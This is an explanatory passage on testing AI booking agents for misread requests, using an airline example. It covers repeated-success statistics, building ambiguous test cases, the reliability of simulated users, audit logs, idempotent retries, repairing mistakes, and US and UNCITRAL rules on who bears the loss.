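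For the other measures, software can compare the system before and after each run. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that work with images, by checking the changes in simulated apps against a list of expected changes. In the flight example, the comparison should show one new ticket and no other changes, so it would also catch an unwanted change to the user's profile.

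A list of expected changes can be too strict if several results are acceptable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. The participants judged 70.6% of the runs the benchmark had marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of the runs it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither set of judgments is fully reliable, because the benchmark has known faults and the participants weren't spending their own money. The airline can reduce such disagreements by accepting any flight that meets the user's requirements.

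### How many repeats and how many requests

If every run has the same chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is:

```text
chance that all k runs succeed = (chance that one run succeeds)^k
```

An agent with a 95% success rate has about an 86% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.95³) and about a 60% chance of succeeding ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰). With a 99% success rate, its chance of succeeding ten times in a row is still only about 90%.

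Real requests differ in difficulty, so the airline should measure repeated success directly. An agent that always gets the same 95 of 100 requests right and always fails the other five succeeds ten times in a row on 95% of requests, not 60%. The airline can run each request ten times and calculate how often three runs picked at random would all be successes. If nine of the ten runs succeed, 84 of the 120 possible combinations of three are all successes, or 70%.

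If an endpoint misreads nothing in 300 independent trials, the test shows only that its misreading rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. An endpoint that misreads 1% of requests has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a misreading (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). At a 1% rate, an airline with 100,000 bookings a year could sell 1,000 wrong tickets.

A useful approximation for tests with no misreadings is:

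```text
highest plausible misreading rate ≈ 3 / number of independent trials
```

To claim a rate under 0.1%, the airline would need about 3,000 trials with no misreadings. A single misreading in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

If the airline runs 30 requests ten times each, it has tested only 30 requests, because repeats don't count as independent trials here. Even if the agent never misreads one, it could consistently misread up to about 10% of the requests that customers send. The test requests must also resemble those of real customers, or the calculation is of little use for live bookings.

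### Building the test set

Each test can start from a fully specified task with the correct values written down. The airline then makes an unclear version by changing one detail. If the agent fails only the unclear version, that change is the likely cause.

| Version | Wording of the date or airport | What the user meant | Good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Tuesday 15 December 2026" | 15 December | Doesn't ask about the date |
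| Unclear date | "next Tuesday" | 8 December | Checks the available context, then asks |
| Same words, other meaning | "next Tuesday" | 15 December | Checks the available context, then asks |
| Settled by the data | "New York", at an airline that flies only to Newark | Newark | Doesn't ask about the airport |

The test set needs both meanings of "next Tuesday". If it contained only the 8 December version, an agent that always assumed the 8th would score 100% without detecting the ambiguity. With both, it would score 50%.

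The airline should also write several paraphrases of each request and check that they keep the same meaning. For example, replacing "next Tuesday" with "Tuesday week" would make an unclear date clear, because in British English "Tuesday week" means a week after the coming Tuesday. Tests with relative dates should run with the clock set to different days, because people may use "next Tuesday" differently on a Monday than on a Saturday.

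Ma and colleagues include tasks in which the user changes the goal partway through or gives a wrong detail. For the airline, the user might correct the date after the agent has held a seat, or ask for JFK but give the code for Newark.

Several calling models should send the requests, because models may differ in how they rewrite the user's words and answer questions. With 50 tasks, two versions, three wordings, four calling models and five repeats, the airline needs 6,000 runs. Those runs would show how consistently the agent handles the 50 tasks, but not how it handles other kinds of request.

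The airline should rerun the same set after any change to the service agent's model or prompt, and compare the results request by request. Suppose the agent succeeds on 282 of 300 requests before a change and 274 after it. The totals could easily differ that much by chance. But if ten requests went from success to failure and only two went the other way, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Keeping some requests hidden from the developers also helps, because then they can't adjust the prompt to fit the whole test.

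### How far to trust simulated users

If the service agent can ask questions, the test needs a user to answer them. Paying people to take part in thousands of runs is expensive, so many benchmarks have a language model play the user from a script.

Simulated users often make the agent's job easier. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human users. It did better with most general-purpose models simulating the user, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. The models tended to give complete information early and rarely complained when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

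An agent's lower score with a simulated user doesn't mean the simulation is more realistic. The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate users than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following their scripts. Prompting GPT-5 mini with more information about how people behave made some of its behavior more human but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

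Changing the simulated user can change the score as much as using a better agent would. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent for 375 customer service tasks and changed only the model playing the user. Across seven user models, the average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. On the airline tasks alone, it ranged from 64% to 92%.

In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated user broke its instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. This had little effect on the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call per successful run. Volunteering information is a serious fault in a test of ambiguity because an agent told that "next Tuesday" means the 15th can pass without noticing that the date was unclear. The 24.4% figure is approximate because the same model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations.

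Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested 18 retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o, a much older model. On the tasks it had always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of the first gap, since the researchers classified each task from just five runs, and an agent that fails a task five times may succeed on the sixth.

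The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The simulated results differed from the actual success rates by an average of 20.3 points for the first group and 11.7 for the second. An airline that tests with only one style of English could miss such a difference.

A model is a more realistic stand-in for the calling agent than for the user, because real calling agents are models too. The airline should therefore test with several actual calling agents and simulate only the person behind them. That simulated person should reveal a fact only when asked, and should sometimes not know the answer or get it wrong, unlike the answerer in Cisco's test, which was always correct. Ma and colleagues use a separate model to check whether the simulated user behaved coherently, which helps identify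 runs that don't test what they should.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the agents' ranking changes, the airline should not rely on the simulated scores to choose between them.

### Keeping the words beside the action

Some misreadings will get past the tests, so the airline needs a record that lets it find and explain them. For a wrong booking, part of that record might be:

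```json
{
  "request_key": "b81f",
  "received_text": "Book me a flight to New York next Tuesday, nothing too expensive.",
  "typed_action": {
    "operation": "buy_ticket",
    "dest_code": "JFK",
    "date": "2026-12-08",
    "total_usd": 380
  },
  "basis": {
    "dest_code": "answer from calling agent",
    "date": "assumed by service agent"
  },
  "approved_by": "calling agent",
  "agent_version": "2026-12-01"
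}
```

The typed action alone looks like an ordinary purchase for 8 December, but the original words and the basis for each value show that the service agent guessed the date. Engineers can then search for other bookings where it made the same guess and add the request to the test set.

If the calling agent rewrote the request, the airline may never have seen the user's own words, so the calling agent should keep its own log under the same key. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that such logs can also help a company show that a user authorised an agent to act.

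The service agent should also check the result after the purchase. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates carrying out an action from verifying its result. For the flight, this means reading the new booking from the booking system and comparing it with the approved request. The check would catch a failed purchase or a ticket for the wrong flight, but not a wrong date in the approved request, so the message to the user should state the date and airport instead of just reporting success.

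### Preventing duplicates and undoing mistakes

To stop a retry from buying a second ticket, the calling agent can attach the same request key to every attempt. The server then returns the result of the first purchase instead of making another.

Gaikwad recommends telling callers how long a key stays valid and where it has to be unique. The server should not store a temporary fault as the final result, or every retry will return the same error. The server should also reject any request that reuses a key with different contents. An agent that changes the date from the 8th to the 15th therefore needs a new key and has to cancel the first ticket separately.

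Some mistakes are easier to undo than others:

| What the agent did | What can repair it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Held a seat | Release the hold | Any holding fee |
| Bought a refundable ticket | Cancel it and refund the money | A delay before the money arrives |
| Bought a non-refundable ticket | Offer a credit or move the user to another flight | Fees or a higher fare |
| Emailed the wrong date to a companion | Send a correction | Plans the companion has already made |
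| Sent passport details to the wrong company | Ask the company to delete them | The company has seen the details |

Releasing a hold is a reversal, because it restores the earlier state. A credit or a correction is a compensating action, which makes up for some of the harm but leaves the original action in place. Before letting an agent use a tool, the airline should decide which repairs it can offer and how long each stays available.

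The order of repairs matters too. If the user reports that the ticket should have been for the 15th, the service agent should try to hold a seat on that day before it cancels the ticket for the 8th. Otherwise, the user could have no ticket if the later flight sells out. The agent should also get the user's approval for the new date and any fees, so a second misreading doesn't make the problem worse.

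A misreading can even remove the chance to repair it. Suppose the airline allows free cancellation within 24 hours of booking for flights at least a week away. On 5 December, the user could cancel a new ticket for the 15th for free, but not one the agent had wrongly bought for the 8th.

### Who bears the loss in the United States

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, covers contracts made by software. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted it. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that an AI agent can probably commit its user to a purchase, even if no person reviews the purchase.

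Under Section 10 of the act, if the two sides agreed on a procedure to detect errors and only one followed it, that side can cancel the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. An agreed read-back might count as such a procedure.

A separate rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software. It applies only if the software gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. The other party can't remove this protection in its terms.

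Suppose a user types "8 December" instead of "15 December" and the airline's agent immediately buys the ticket. The user could cancel under this rule if they met the other conditions. But if the user wrote "next Tuesday" and the airline's agent misread it, the software made the error. The act's official comments leave such cases to any error procedure the parties agreed on or, if there is none, to the contract and the general law of mistake. The same seems to apply if the user's own calling agent chose the wrong date.

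The Future of Privacy Forum reads the protection more broadly, as letting people cancel an AI agent's purchase if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. This reading would help more users, but the act's wording covers only an individual's own error.

A confirmation screen can therefore shift risk from the airline to the user, because users lose this protection once they have had a chance to correct their own mistake, even if they approved the purchase without reading it closely. The act doesn't directly address whether a prompt that only the calling agent saw counts as such a chance.

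### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template that countries can adopt, so it has no legal force by itself.

Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Without an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The calling agent's purchase would normally count as the user's action, and the service agent's actions as the airline's. UNCITRAL (2025) stresses in its guide to the law that attribution does not settle who is liable. The law also leaves open any claim the user may have against the calling agent's provider.

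Article 8, which is optional, limits when the other side can rely on an unexpected action. It applies if both of these conditions hold:

- The party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

If a calling agent orders 100 tickets for a user who asked for one, and the airline has seen the original request, the airline may be unable to enforce the order. A ticket for the wrong Tuesday is harder to dispute, because the user might reasonably have expected that an agent could misread "next Tuesday", and the airline may have had no reason to suspect a mistake. The user would have a stronger argument if the calling agent had told the airline about the meeting on the 16th. The logs would be evidence of what each side knew.

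### Recent rulings and card disputes

In a 2026 case on a related question, the US Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted an order that had stopped Perplexity's shopping agent from buying on Amazon for its users. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court found Amazon unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking laws. The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

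PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports that the court treated the person directing the agent as the one who accesses the site. That could support holding users responsible for what their agents do, but the case was about website access, not a mistaken purchase.

A user may also try to recover the money through their bank. Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) calls the legal protections for an agent's mistakes "murky". Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), and the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the user authorised.

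PYMNTS also reports that a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This is an opinion rather than a rule, and it would be hard to apply to an unclear request. A $520 ticket plainly exceeds a $400 limit, but if the user asked only for "nothing too expensive", the user and the provider could disagree about whether the agent exceeded its instructions.
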